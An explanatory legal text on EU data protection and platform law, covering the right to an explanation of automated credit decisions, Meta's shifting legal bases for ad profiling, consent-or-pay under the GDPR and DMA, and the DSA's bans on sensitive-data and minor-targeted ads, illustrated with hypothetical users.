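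The sceptics also pointed out that a company has to provide the information under Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything, so it can only describe the system in general. Since Article 15 repeats the same words, they argued, it should have the same meaning. One answer is that people can make an Article 15 request after the decision, when there is a result to explain. Another is that someone who knows exactly how a model turns inputs into results, and knows their own inputs, can work out why they got their result. That is realistic for a score with five factors, but with thousands of inputs, a general description would tell the person very little about their own case.

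The sceptics' most durable point was that such a right would cover little, because it applies only to Article 22 decisions and is limited by trade secrets. The article *Slave to the Algorithm?* likewise described the law on when people can invoke any such right as "restrictive, unclear, or even paradoxical".

Selbst and Powles proposed that an explanation should contain at least enough information to enable people to exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. A commentary published by SCL (2018), a British society for technology lawyers, agreed that the right exists but argued that both sides of the debate had neglected the controller's accountability. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles, which will be difficult for decisions it cannot explain internally.

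### A phone contract for €10 a month

The case that reached the Court of Justice (CJEU), *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found this insufficient for her to understand her score.

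That ruling became final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to act because it considered that the agency had already said enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK then sued the city. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
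- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account. There was reason to check it, because the score the agency had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a €10 contract on the basis of the agency's assessment.

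In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much the agency had to reveal. On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled, in case C-203/22, that a person affected by an Article 22 decision has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form.

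The Court's reasoning resembles Selbst and Powles's test. Comparing language versions, the Court found that "meaningful" suggests useful information in some and important or relevant information in others, and it treated these meanings as complementary. It then reasoned from the right's purpose that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it, so Article 15(1)(h) has to give them enough information to use their rights under Article 22(3). Recital 71 supported this reading, but the right rests on Article 15.

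The Court did not adopt the expert's list. A company cannot satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also cannot refuse on the ground that its system is too complex to explain. People must be able to understand which of their data the company used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, adds that they must also be able to understand how the company used them. For profiling like the agency's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

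If the agency had sent the operator a different credit profile from the one it disclosed to CK, she could demand the real profile under her general right of access to her data. The agency would also have to explain how it had arrived at that result.

### Explaining an invented score

Suppose a phone company refuses a contract to Jonas, an invented customer, because a credit agency's software gave him 35 points and the company accepts only people with at least 60. The company always follows the score, so under the *SCHUFA* ruling the agency has itself made an Article 22 decision. Its software starts everyone at 50 points and makes three adjustments:

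| Fact | Adjustment | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills in the past three years | None: +20. One or more: −15 | One bill: −15 |
| Time at current address | Under one year: −10. One to three years: 0. Over three years: +10 | Eight months: −10 |
| New credit contracts in the past six months | None: +10. One or two: 0. Three or more: −10 | None: +10 |

Jonas asks for an explanation. If the agency replies that it "used statistical methods to evaluate socio-demographic and payment data", he learns nothing that he could dispute. The answer would be the same for every customer, including those who passed. A letter that meets the Court's standard could read:

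> Our software calculated your credit score, and the phone company refused your contract because the score was too low. We used three facts about you. A debt collector reported an unpaid electricity bill of €84 from March 2025. You moved to your current address eight months ago. You have not taken out any new credit in the past six months. The unpaid bill lowered your score the most. Your recent move also lowered it, and having no new credit raised it. Your score would have been high enough for this contract without the bill, but not if you had only lived at your address for longer, even for more than three years. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with the result, you can send us your comments and ask a member of staff to review it.

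Without the bill on record, Jonas would gain 20 points instead of losing 15, which would bring him to 70. With more than three years at his address but the bill still on record, he would reach only 55. If he paid the bill on time, he now knows which record to dispute and that correcting it would change the outcome.

Jonas could also have followed the table, because it has only three rows. A commercial model may have hundreds of inputs that affect one another, and a printout of it would be useless to almost everyone. The agency can still test such a model by changing one input and running it again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who included a leading sceptic of the right, proposed explanations of this kind in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, and the Court later suggested the method as a way to satisfy the right.

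The method leaves a company some choice over what it tells people. If the phone company accepted customers with at least 55 points, Jonas would have passed either without the bill or after more than three years at his address. The agency could truthfully mention only the address, and he might never learn that his score included a bill he had in fact paid. The agency's duty to tell people which data it used prevents this, so a sentence about what would have changed the result is not always enough.

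Even with a good explanation, Jonas has to act on it himself. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which information gives people an illusion of a remedy, and observe that individual privacy rights have historically put an unreasonable burden on the average person. CK's experience supports this point, since more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the Court's judgment, in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year.

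### Trade secrets

Companies that score people often argue that an explanation would help competitors copy their model or help customers manipulate it. Austrian law generally denied people the right of access if the answer would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

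If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides whether the applicant may see all or part of it. Recital 63 recognises trade secrets as a limit on access but adds that the result should not be "a refusal to provide all information".

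In Jonas's case, the agency could show the authority its full table and argue that the exact points are secret. The authority might agree and still order the agency to send the letter, which contains no points and would be of little use to a competitor. Protecting trade secrets is a much better reason to withhold a model's code than to withhold the fact that someone was refused a phone contract because of an €84 bill.

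The judgment is less clear about procedure. The Vienna court had asked what rights a person should have if only the authority or the judge sees the secret material, but the Court of Justice did not specify any. It also did not say whether a company must approach the authority as soon as it wants to withhold something or can wait for the person to complain. If a company waits, only people persistent enough to complain will challenge its decision to withhold.

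### What a platform user can ask for

Marta, the hypothetical user in Vienna, wants to know why her video feed is full of diet videos. Under Article 15 she can obtain a copy of her personal data, and the platform must tell her why it uses the data, who receives them and, where possible, how long it will keep them. The copy should include both what she typed in and data the platform has generated about her, such as an inferred interest in weight loss. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court treated the agency's own credit profile of CK in the same way.

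She may therefore learn that she watched eleven diet videos to the end in October and that the platform has labelled her as interested in dieting. But the data would not show her how much weight the ranking gives to finished videos, or whether the label affected the ranking. And if the platform deletes each prediction as soon as it has sorted the feed, she cannot get a copy of the predictions either.

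Marta needs the logic to get those answers, and her claim to it is weaker. The Court's ruling covers decisions under Article 22, and an ordinary feed ranking is not normally one. She could point to the words "at least in those cases" in Article 15(1)(h), which imply that a controller may sometimes owe an explanation in other cases. Recital 63 helps her more, since it mentions a right to know the logic of any automatic processing of personal data. The platform would reply that a recital cannot extend an article, and that the legislators would not have mentioned Article 22 if they had wanted to require an explanation for every automated system.

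Both readings are arguable, but the text better supports the platform's. "At least" sets a minimum, and Article 15 does not specify when a platform must provide more. In its 2018 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party called it "good practice" to explain the logic of profiling outside Article 22, a term regulators do not usually use for a legal duty. Marta can still insist on fair and transparent processing under Article 5, and under recital 60 people should be informed of profiling and its consequences. A platform could probably satisfy both provisions with a general description.

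Users are entitled to an explanation when a platform makes an automated decision about their account that seriously affects them. Danny Mekić was entitled to one from X because an Amsterdam court treated the hidden restriction of his account as an Article 22 decision. Users therefore have to show how much an automated system has affected them before they can find out how it works. The DSA partly fills this gap by requiring platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems, regardless of the effect on any one user.

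### The proposal to refuse abusive requests

Under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, companies can already refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee for it, if it is manifestly unfounded or excessive, for instance because someone keeps repeating it. The company must prove this. The person's motive has mattered little so far. In October 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against his dentist.

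The Commission's Digital Omnibus would give more weight to a person's motive for making an access request. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating text of 22 June, shows the Commission's wording and the governments' changes to it. Under the Commission's version, a company could refuse an access request from someone who abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive, and the accompanying recital would treat "overly broad and undifferentiated" requests as excessive too.

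The Commission is targeting people who file a request in the hope that the company will mishandle it, and then demand compensation, as well as people who offer to withdraw their request in return for a benefit. A small business may find it cheaper to pay than to search its records or hire a lawyer. The Commission justifies the lower standard of proof by arguing that abuse depends on the person's conduct and intentions, which a company can rarely establish with certainty. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the practical effect speculative for now, because a company would still have to show that the person had abused the right.

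Critics worry about people who need the data for a legitimate dispute. EDRi (2026) argues that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing, discrimination and profiling. In *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*, the European consumer organisation BEUC calls on legislators to reject the restrictions.

The most concrete objection comes from a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). They applied the proposed rules to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers had asked for their data and for information about how the app matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. The drivers won access to much of this on appeal in 2023. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec argue that under the proposed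 rules, a company could object that such drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute rather than protecting their data.

That objection might not succeed. Drivers who want to know how software has assessed them are using their data protection rights, even if they also hope to win an employment case. But the company would have another ground for refusal, which a driver would have to spend time and money contesting before seeing any data. The study is a legal thought experiment, so it cannot show how often companies would use that ground.

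The governments' June draft is more cautious. A company would have to demonstrate an "abusive intention", and repeated requests would not automatically be excessive. The Court of Justice had already required proof of such an intention in January 2025, in a case about a man who had sent 77 complaints to the Austrian data protection authority. However, the draft may go further than the Commission in two respects. Its wording is not limited to requests for access, so it could also affect requests to correct or delete data. Its examples of abuse also include using a right with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". An employer might try that argument against any worker who requests data during a lawsuit.

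The governments adopted their final position four months after this draft, so the wording may have changed. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, and Parliament should have its own in February.

The difference between the versions also affects research on platforms. Researchers who study feeds sometimes ask volunteers to request their data from a platform and donate it to the project. Under the Commission's wording, a platform could argue that the volunteers want to help a study rather than protect their data. Under the June draft, the platform would have to prove that they meant to abuse the right.

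## Refusing profiling for advertising under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a user who doesn't want a platform to profile her for ads can refuse or withdraw her consent, or object to the use of her data for direct marketing. How much she has to do, and how sure she can be of succeeding, depends on the legal basis the platform has chosen. Since 2018 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has changed its legal basis from contract to legitimate interests and then to consent, and much of the law on ad profiling comes from disputes over those changes.

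### Consent and objection

Article 4(11) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed by a statement or a clear action. The Court of Justice held in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that it has consent, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. If a user switched on personalised ads with one tap, the platform cannot make them write to customer service to switch them off.

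Whether consent is free also depends on what happens to people who refuse. Under Article 7(4), courts and authorities must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. According to recital 42, consent is not free if people cannot refuse it without detriment. The later dispute about Meta's subscription is largely about whether a monthly fee is such a detriment.

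Under Article 21, people can generally object only to processing based on legitimate interests or a public task, and they must give reasons relating to their own situation. The company may continue if it demonstrates compelling grounds that override their interests. For direct marketing, Article 21(2) and (3) let people object whatever the legal basis and without giving reasons, and the company must stop regardless of its commercial interest.

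This objection also covers profiling, but only "to the extent that it is related to such direct marketing". If Marta objects, the platform may no longer use her viewing history to show her ads for running shoes. It may still use that history to rank her videos if it has a legal basis. She will still see ads, which the platform can choose by the subject of the video next to them.

| Legal basis for ad profiling | If Marta does nothing | How she refuses |
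|---|---|---|
| Consent | The platform may not profile her for ads | She declines, or withdraws her consent later |
| Legitimate interests | The platform profiles her | She objects to direct marketing, without giving reasons |
| Contract | The platform profiles her | She has no consent to withdraw and no general right to object, so she depends on the ads counting as direct marketing |

The middle column matters most in practice because many people never open their settings. Suppose only 5% of a platform's 10 million users do. The platform can profile at least 9.5 million users for ads if it relies on legitimate interests, but only those who agreed if it needs consent.

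The GDPR does not define direct marketing, and Meta has disputed that the term covers its ads. Tanya O'Carroll, a British campaigner, sued the company in London in 2022 under the United Kingdom's version of Article 21. Meta argued that its advertisers target groups of at least 100 people and never individuals. The British data protection authority intervened in support of O'Carroll's reading. In March 2025, shortly before the trial, Meta settled and agreed to stop using her data to target ads at her. The settlement does not bind courts in other cases, but Meta's argument was not strong, because its system has to profile a person to decide whether they belong in a group of 100 likely buyers, and Article 21(2) expressly covers such profiling.

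Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the DSA bans platforms from using sensitive data for ad profiling and from targeting minors with ads based on profiling, even if the user has agreed to it.

### Meta's first basis: the contract

When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, Meta required users to accept new terms of service to keep their accounts. It treated personalised ads as part of the service it provided under those terms, and so claimed that profiling was "necessary" for the contract. The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints the same day. It argued that Meta was presenting a demand for consent as a contract to avoid the rules that consent must be free and that people can withdraw it.

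The Irish Data Protection Commission led the investigation and at first sided with Meta on the main point. Its draft decisions criticised the company for failing to tell users clearly which legal basis it relied on, but accepted that a contract could be one. Authorities in several other countries objected, and in December 2022 the EDPB overruled the Irish regulator. In January 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, and gave it three months to bring its processing into line. (A further €5.5 million for WhatsApp that month concerned service improvement and security.)

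Meta argued that Facebook users contract for a personalised service that includes ads. Its opponents answered that people join to keep in touch with friends, which Meta can offer without profiling them for advertisers. Meta's reading would also have let a company make almost any processing "necessary" by describing it in its terms. Facebook may well need ad revenue, but a company can sell ads without profiling the people who see them.

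### Legitimate interests and the ruling of July 2023

On 5 April 2023 Meta switched its legal basis for profiling to legitimate interests. European users could then object, but Meta still profiled everyone who did not. This arrangement lasted only a few months because of a case that a competition authority had started.

In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Meta from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. The sources included Instagram, WhatsApp, and outside websites and apps that contain Meta's tools, such as its "Like" button. Meta challenged the order in Düsseldorf, and the court there referred questions about the GDPR to the Court of Justice.

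The Court answered on 4 July 2023 in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). It applied the strict necessity test mentioned earlier to the contract legal basis. Personalised content may be useful to people, but a social network can apparently offer an equivalent service without personalisation, so the processing did not seem indispensable.

A company that relies on legitimate interests must pursue a lawful interest, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not override its own. Meta could cite recital 47 for the first condition, since it names direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest, but the Court found that users' interests overrode Meta's. It held that users cannot reasonably expect a social network, even a free one, to use their data for personalised ads without their consent. It also stressed the scale of the tracking, which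 covered much of what people did online and could make them feel that their private lives were constantly being watched.

That left consent as a legal basis. The Court held that a dominant company can obtain valid consent, but it treated dominance as an important factor, and Meta has to prove that its users chose freely. Users must be able to refuse, without giving up the whole service, individual kinds of processing that the contract does not require. Meta must therefore offer them, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without that processing. The Court also thought it appropriate to let users consent separately to the use of data from outside Facebook.

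Ten days later the Norwegian data protection authority temporarily banned Meta from relying on contract or legitimate interests as the legal basis for behavioural ads in Norway. The EDPB extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area in October 2023. By then Meta had announced that it would ask for consent.

### Consent or pay

From November 2023, Facebook and Instagram users could either agree to personalised ads or pay for a version without ads. The subscription initially cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 in the phone apps. Meta relied on the Court's words about an "appropriate fee".

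Consumer groups opposed Meta's scheme at once. According to BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), the organisation and 19 of its members complained to the network of consumer protection authorities in November 2023, and members in eight countries complained to data protection authorities the following February. Under the GDPR, they objected that people whose friends, clubs and customers are on Facebook cannot easily leave, so a fee for privacy pushes them into consenting to profiling. Meta's argument is that running a social network costs money, and that nobody has a right to use it free while refusing the ads that fund it. Several national authorities had already accepted in principle similar offers from newspapers.

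The data protection authorities of the Netherlands, Norway and Hamburg asked the EDPB for its view. In Opinion 08/2024, adopted on 17 April 2024, the board concluded that large online platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between behavioural ads and a fee. It advised them to consider also offering a free version without behavioural advertising. Platforms could earn money from that version with ads based on the content on the screen or topics the user has picked. The board did not rule out fees, but said platforms should assess in each case whether a fee is appropriate and how high it can be without pressuring people into consenting.

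Meta replied that the Court had already accepted the subscription model in 2023 and that the opinion could not change this. It also asked the EU's General Court to annul the opinion, but the General Court dismissed the action in April 2025, essentially because the opinion does not itself change Meta's legal position. National authorities still have to apply the GDPR to the facts, and Meta can challenge their decisions.

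Meta reads more into the 2023 judgment than its wording supports. The Court was not reviewing an actual subscription, since Meta launched one four months later, and it did not say when a fee is "necessary" or what amount is "appropriate". The judgment makes it hard to argue that charging is always unlawful, but it does not establish that €12.99 a month was acceptable or that a fee can be the only alternative to tracking.

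### The fine under the Digital Markets Act

The first decision against consent or pay came under another law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022. It sets rules for "gatekeepers", a few large technology companies that the Commission designates because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs consent to combine personal data from its designated services with data from its other services, and people who refuse must get a less personalised but equivalent alternative, as SCL's *European Commission says Meta's "pay or consent" model breaches Digital Markets Act* explains. The DMA uses the GDPR's standard of consent, but only the Commission decides on breaches.

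The Commission opened its case on 25 March 2024 (European Commission, *Commission decision opening proceedings pursuant to Article 20(1)*, 2024) and issued preliminary findings against Meta on 1 July. Meta told Fortune (2024) that its subscription followed "the direction of the highest court in Europe". In November 2024 it nevertheless cut the subscription price and added a free option with "less personalised ads". Meta said these ads would use what a person was viewing in the current session and a few other details, such as age, gender, location and how the person responds to ads.

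On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act (DMA) (European Commission, *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). The decision covered only the period from March 2024, when the DMA's duties became binding, to November 2024, when Meta stopped offering a choice of just two options (SCL, *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*). Meta had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties (Munch, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*, 2025). The fine was small for a company of Meta's size, roughly a third of one day's revenue. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or about $668 million a day.

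The decision does not settle the dispute under the GDPR. *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?* explains that the Commission reads the DMA as requiring both valid consent and a "specific choice", and derives the ban on charging from the second requirement. A gatekeeper that gives away the personalised version may not charge for the less personalised one, because only people who refuse personalisation would have to pay for access. Newspapers and small dating apps are not gatekeepers, so for them the question is still whether consent is freely given under the GDPR.

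Meta has appealed. Lamb (2025), a vice president of its legal department, sets out its case in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*. He argues that the Commission disregarded the 2023 judgment and made Meta the only company in Europe that cannot offer just a subscription and a free service with ads. He also objects that telecoms and news companies provide services people consider essential without having to give them away.

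Lamb says the less personalised ads use almost 90% less data. He reports that in Meta's early results, they led to 70% fewer purchases and similar actions on its own services than personalised ads, and 61% fewer elsewhere. Users also closed almost 800% more ads as "irrelevant", "repetitive" or the like. That figure is hard to interpret without a starting rate, since it could mean a rise from one ad in 10,000 to about nine. The drop in sales is more informative, though it also comes from Meta, which was fighting the decision. It suggests that refusing personalised ads costs Meta and its advertisers real money, which would support charging some fee under the GDPR. It is less relevant under Article 5(2) of the DMA, which requires the alternative even if it earns less.

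### The screens of January 2026

The Commission continued to examine the November 2024 version. In October 2025 Meta (2025) warned investors that further changes to less personalised ads could significantly reduce its European revenue. On 8 December the Commission announced that Meta had committed to giving users an effective choice between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation (European Commission, *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025). The advertising trade publication The Current quotes the Commission as calling the revised option "a very good step forward".

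Meta began showing the new screens in January 2026. According to its yearly DMA compliance report (Meta, 2026), the first screen asks users whether they want to subscribe or "use free of charge with ads". Those who choose ads then click "Agree" on a second screen, and only afterwards choose between personalised and less personalised ads. Meta planned to stop letting users dismiss these screens starting in March. A subscription for one account now costs €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps. Each further Facebook or Instagram account adds €4 or €5 respectively, so using both services in the apps costs €12.99.

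Suppose Marta wants to stay on Instagram for free with as little tracking as possible. The first screen does not mention this option. She reaches it only after choosing ads and agreeing to the use of her data for them. If she concludes from the first screen that she must pay to avoid personalised ads, she may spend €96 a year to do so.

BEUC criticises this order for the same reason. It acknowledges one improvement, the removal of a screen that told people they were "all set" before they had seen the less personalised option. But it found that the new screens describe personalised ads more favourably and give little information about the tracking behind them, and that they probably preselect personalised ads for people who never reached that choice in the earlier version. Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026) calls for all three options to appear on the first screen, with none preselected.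 It also calls for ads that are not personalised at all, which goes further than the DMA's "less personalised" alternative.

People who choose less personalised ads also get ad breaks, which pause their browsing. The DMA allows a lower quality of service only where it results directly from the lack of data. BEUC argues that missing data does not force Meta to interrupt anybody, and this seems technically right. Meta may need the breaks to make up for ads that earn less, but the exception does not mention lost revenue. Draft guidelines by the Commission and the EDPB on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together likewise say that the alternative should match the original in performance, experience and conditions of access.

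In March 2026 BEUC called on the Commission to impose periodic penalties, and on data protection authorities to decide the complaints about Meta's data collection. The consumer authorities' joint action was also still open. Another case may affect the wording of the first screen. In September 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice whether a company misleads consumers by advertising a service as free when it makes money from their data.

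As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a final view of the new screens, and the General Court does not appear to have ruled on the fine. Meta's July investor outlook no longer named less personalised ads among its legal risks, but it listed only examples, so this does not show that the case is over. Meta planned to send users who chose ads and clicked "OK" on the last screen two reminders during 2026 to complete their choice, and a third in January 2027 that they cannot dismiss. The Commission had said that it would collect evidence on how many people choose each option. Those numbers would help to show whether the order of the screens steers people, particularly if Meta tested a version with all three options side by side.

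### What consent does not cover

Even with a user's valid consent, a platform may not use all the data it has collected for advertising. Max Schrems sued Meta in Austria over its handling of his data, including ads apparently aimed at gay men. He had not stated his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile, but he mentioned it at a public panel in Vienna in 2019. Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether Meta could target ads using all the data it held on him, and whether his public remark made a difference.

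In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided on 4 October 2024, the Court held that a social network may not use all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data", whether the data comes from the platform itself or from outside sites and apps. The Court relied on the principle of data minimisation in Article 5, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. This principle applies to every legal basis, so asking for consent does not remove the limit.

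The Court did not set a maximum number of months or list the types of data a platform must leave out, so national courts and authorities have to decide what is proportionate. If Marta looked at running shoes last week, her platform has a plausible reason to use that for an ad today. The platform would find it much harder to justify keeping a record of everything she looked at in 2019, or treating a visit to a clinic's website like a visit to a shoe shop. BEUC quotes the EDPB's similar view that excessive tracking is harder to reconcile with data minimisation than ads based on preferences people have actively chosen.

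The Court accepted that Schrems may have made his sexual orientation "manifestly public" by mentioning it in the panel discussion, which would lift the GDPR's special protection for that statement. But the statement did not count as consent to tracking, and it did not allow Meta to collect other data about his orientation from partner apps and websites to show him ads.

### Whether paying reduces the data

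If data minimisation limits collection to what a purpose requires, a platform that stops showing someone ads should also stop collecting the data it needs only for ads. *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Instagram, Facebook and X. Two of the researchers opened accounts in the EU, used them with ads, subscribed to the ad-free version for a month and then went back to ads. They obtained copies of their data under the right of access before subscribing, three weeks into the subscription and a week after returning to ads.

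The researchers then sorted the files in these copies by purpose. Some related only to advertising, some were unrelated to it, and many could serve both advertising and other purposes. Two people classified the 365 files independently and agreed on 336. A third person decided the rest.

| Platform | Files in the copy | Files only about ads | Of these, gone during the subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
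| Instagram | 79 | 7 | 4 |
| Facebook | 203 | 12 | 5 |
| X | 83 | 6 | 0 |

The files that disappeared from the Meta accounts included records of the ads people had seen or clicked. A later comparison suggested that Meta had deleted the contents of these files rather than hidden them for the month. Both Meta services kept a list of categories that advertisers use to reach a person, but did not add to it. Facebook added new entries to its record of ads and advertisers the user had hidden. X went further and recorded when people installed or logged in to other mobile apps, so that it could later link these events to an ad. It also kept the accounts in "lookalike" audiences, groups of people whom advertisers want to reach because they resemble existing customers.

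These file counts are only a rough measure of the data, because a file can contain one line or thousands. Of the three files that Instagram kept, two were apparently records of the subscription and the user's consents, which Meta needs to honour the user's choice. The third, a list of advertising categories, is harder to justify while the user sees no ads, although Meta might argue that subscribers can return to ads at any time. The study used two accounts on each platform, so it cannot show how common these practices are. The researchers also could not check whether the companies had handed over everything they held.

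All the files with mixed or unrelated purposes remained, 72 on Instagram and 191 on Facebook. This is consistent with Meta's statement in its compliance report that it continues to personalise content other than ads. Meta still ranks a subscriber's feed by profiling her, and the same viewing history can serve both the feed and the ads.

In May 2025, Mousavi and colleagues surveyed 255 EU residents, including 78 in legal jobs and 90 in technical ones. The sample came from an online survey service and does not represent the EU's population. While 69% of respondents thought that platforms should collect less data from people with ad-free subscriptions, only 17% believed that platforms would. Among those who wanted less collection, 63% expected no reduction. The legal and technical groups gave much the same answers as everyone else. About a third of respondents said that unchanged data collection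 would affect their decision to subscribe. Many of those who said it would not mainly wanted to get rid of the ads or regarded data collection as inevitable.

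## Targeted ads the DSA forbids and the information it requires

Under the GDPR, people can agree to ads based on profiling or refuse them. The DSA adds rules that users cannot waive. It forbids these ads only if they use sensitive data or target minors. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that some members of the European Parliament had wanted to ban them altogether.

### What a platform must tell the viewer

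Article 26(1) applies to each ad and each viewer separately. The platform must label the ad and name the advertiser, as well as the payer if they differ, for instance when an agency pays for a shoe brand's ad. It must also give the viewer "meaningful information" about the main parameters used to target the ad and, where applicable, about how to change those parameters. The viewer must be able to reach this information directly from the ad, so a general help-centre page is not enough.

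The words "where applicable" weaken the duty to explain how to change the parameters. If the platform has a setting for ad topics, it must point Marta to that setting, but Article 26 does not clearly oblige it to create one for every parameter. A platform that showed her an ad because of her age and city may have no setting that lets her change those parameters.

It is also unclear how precise the explanation has to be. If an advertiser targets men under 30, the platform could tell the viewer that, or only that his age and gender played a role. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the word "meaningful" supports requiring the more precise explanation. In November 2024 one of them looked up the explanations for ads he had received. Facebook told him that an ad was for people aged 25 and older in the Netherlands who had interacted with ads about topics such as video games and clothing. LinkedIn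 named factors such as his country and his inferred seniority at work, but didn't explain how they had mattered. Only Facebook's answer would have helped him correct a wrong assumption, though one person's ads on one day are weak evidence of how either platform usually behaves.

Influencers' paid posts fall under a lighter rule. The platform must let users declare that a post is commercial and must label the posts they declare, but it does not have to look for undeclared advertising.

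### A ban that consent cannot lift

Article 26(3) of the DSA forbids platforms from showing ads based on profiling "using special categories of personal data", such as data on health, religion or political opinions. The GDPR also restricts the use of this data, but makes an exception for people who give explicit consent. If Marta, who has diabetes, ticks a box that lets a platform use her health data for ads, her consent may satisfy the GDPR, but the DSA still forbids the platform from showing her ads based on profiling with that data.

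| Ads based on profiling | GDPR | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| With special categories of data | Allowed only with explicit consent | Forbidden |
| Shown to a minor | Requires consent, which a parent must give below a national age limit of 13 to 16 | Forbidden if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor |
| With an adult's other data | Requires a legal basis, in practice usually consent | Allowed, but the platform must explain the ad |

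The ban takes a choice away from Marta, which the DSA's preamble justifies by the risk of manipulation and discrimination. The ban is also easier to enforce, because an authority that finds such an ad does not have to work out whether the user understood a consent screen months earlier.

The ban covers only ads based on profiling, so contextual ads remain legal. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of an ad for weight-loss pills next to content about eating disorders, which can do harm even though the platform has used no data about the viewer. They also argue that a company that selects ads using a man's own statement that he is gay does not "evaluate" him, and so does not profile him. The GDPR would still require his explicit consent.

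This gap for declared information is probably narrower than it looks. A platform that ranks ads by predicting the man's clicks is profiling him, and if his stated orientation is one of the inputs, that profiling uses special category data. To stay outside the ban, the platform would have to leave his stated orientation out of the prediction.

The bans apply only to online platforms, and most newspapers' websites are not online platforms. But Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that ad networks are platforms, and that the space they fill on other websites can count as their own interface. If so, the bans also cover the ads a network places on a news site. They ask the Commission or other regulators to clarify the point.

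### Interests that reveal a belief or an illness

In 2021, Meta and Google decided to stop letting advertisers target people explicitly by special categories of data. But a platform can still reach much the same people through their interests. The Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories broadly. In 2022, it held that publishing the names of both partners in a couple can reveal their sexual orientation. In the 2023 case about Meta, it extended the protection to visits to websites about sensitive subjects, whether or not the resulting inference is correct or intended. In October 2024, in *Lindenapotheke*, it treated orders for medicines from an online pharmacy as health data.

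Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius apply the ban to a hypothetical social network that records a user's frequent visits to a page of kosher recipes. On a narrow reading, the network breaks the law only if it lets advertisers target the user as Jewish. On a broad reading, it also breaks the law if it offers advertisers only the category "interested in recipes", because it assigned that category using visits that suggest the user's religion. They prefer the broad reading. Article 26(3) prohibits "using" the data, and recital 69 describes this as "including" the use of profiling categories based on it. The word "including" would make no sense if the ban covered only such categories.

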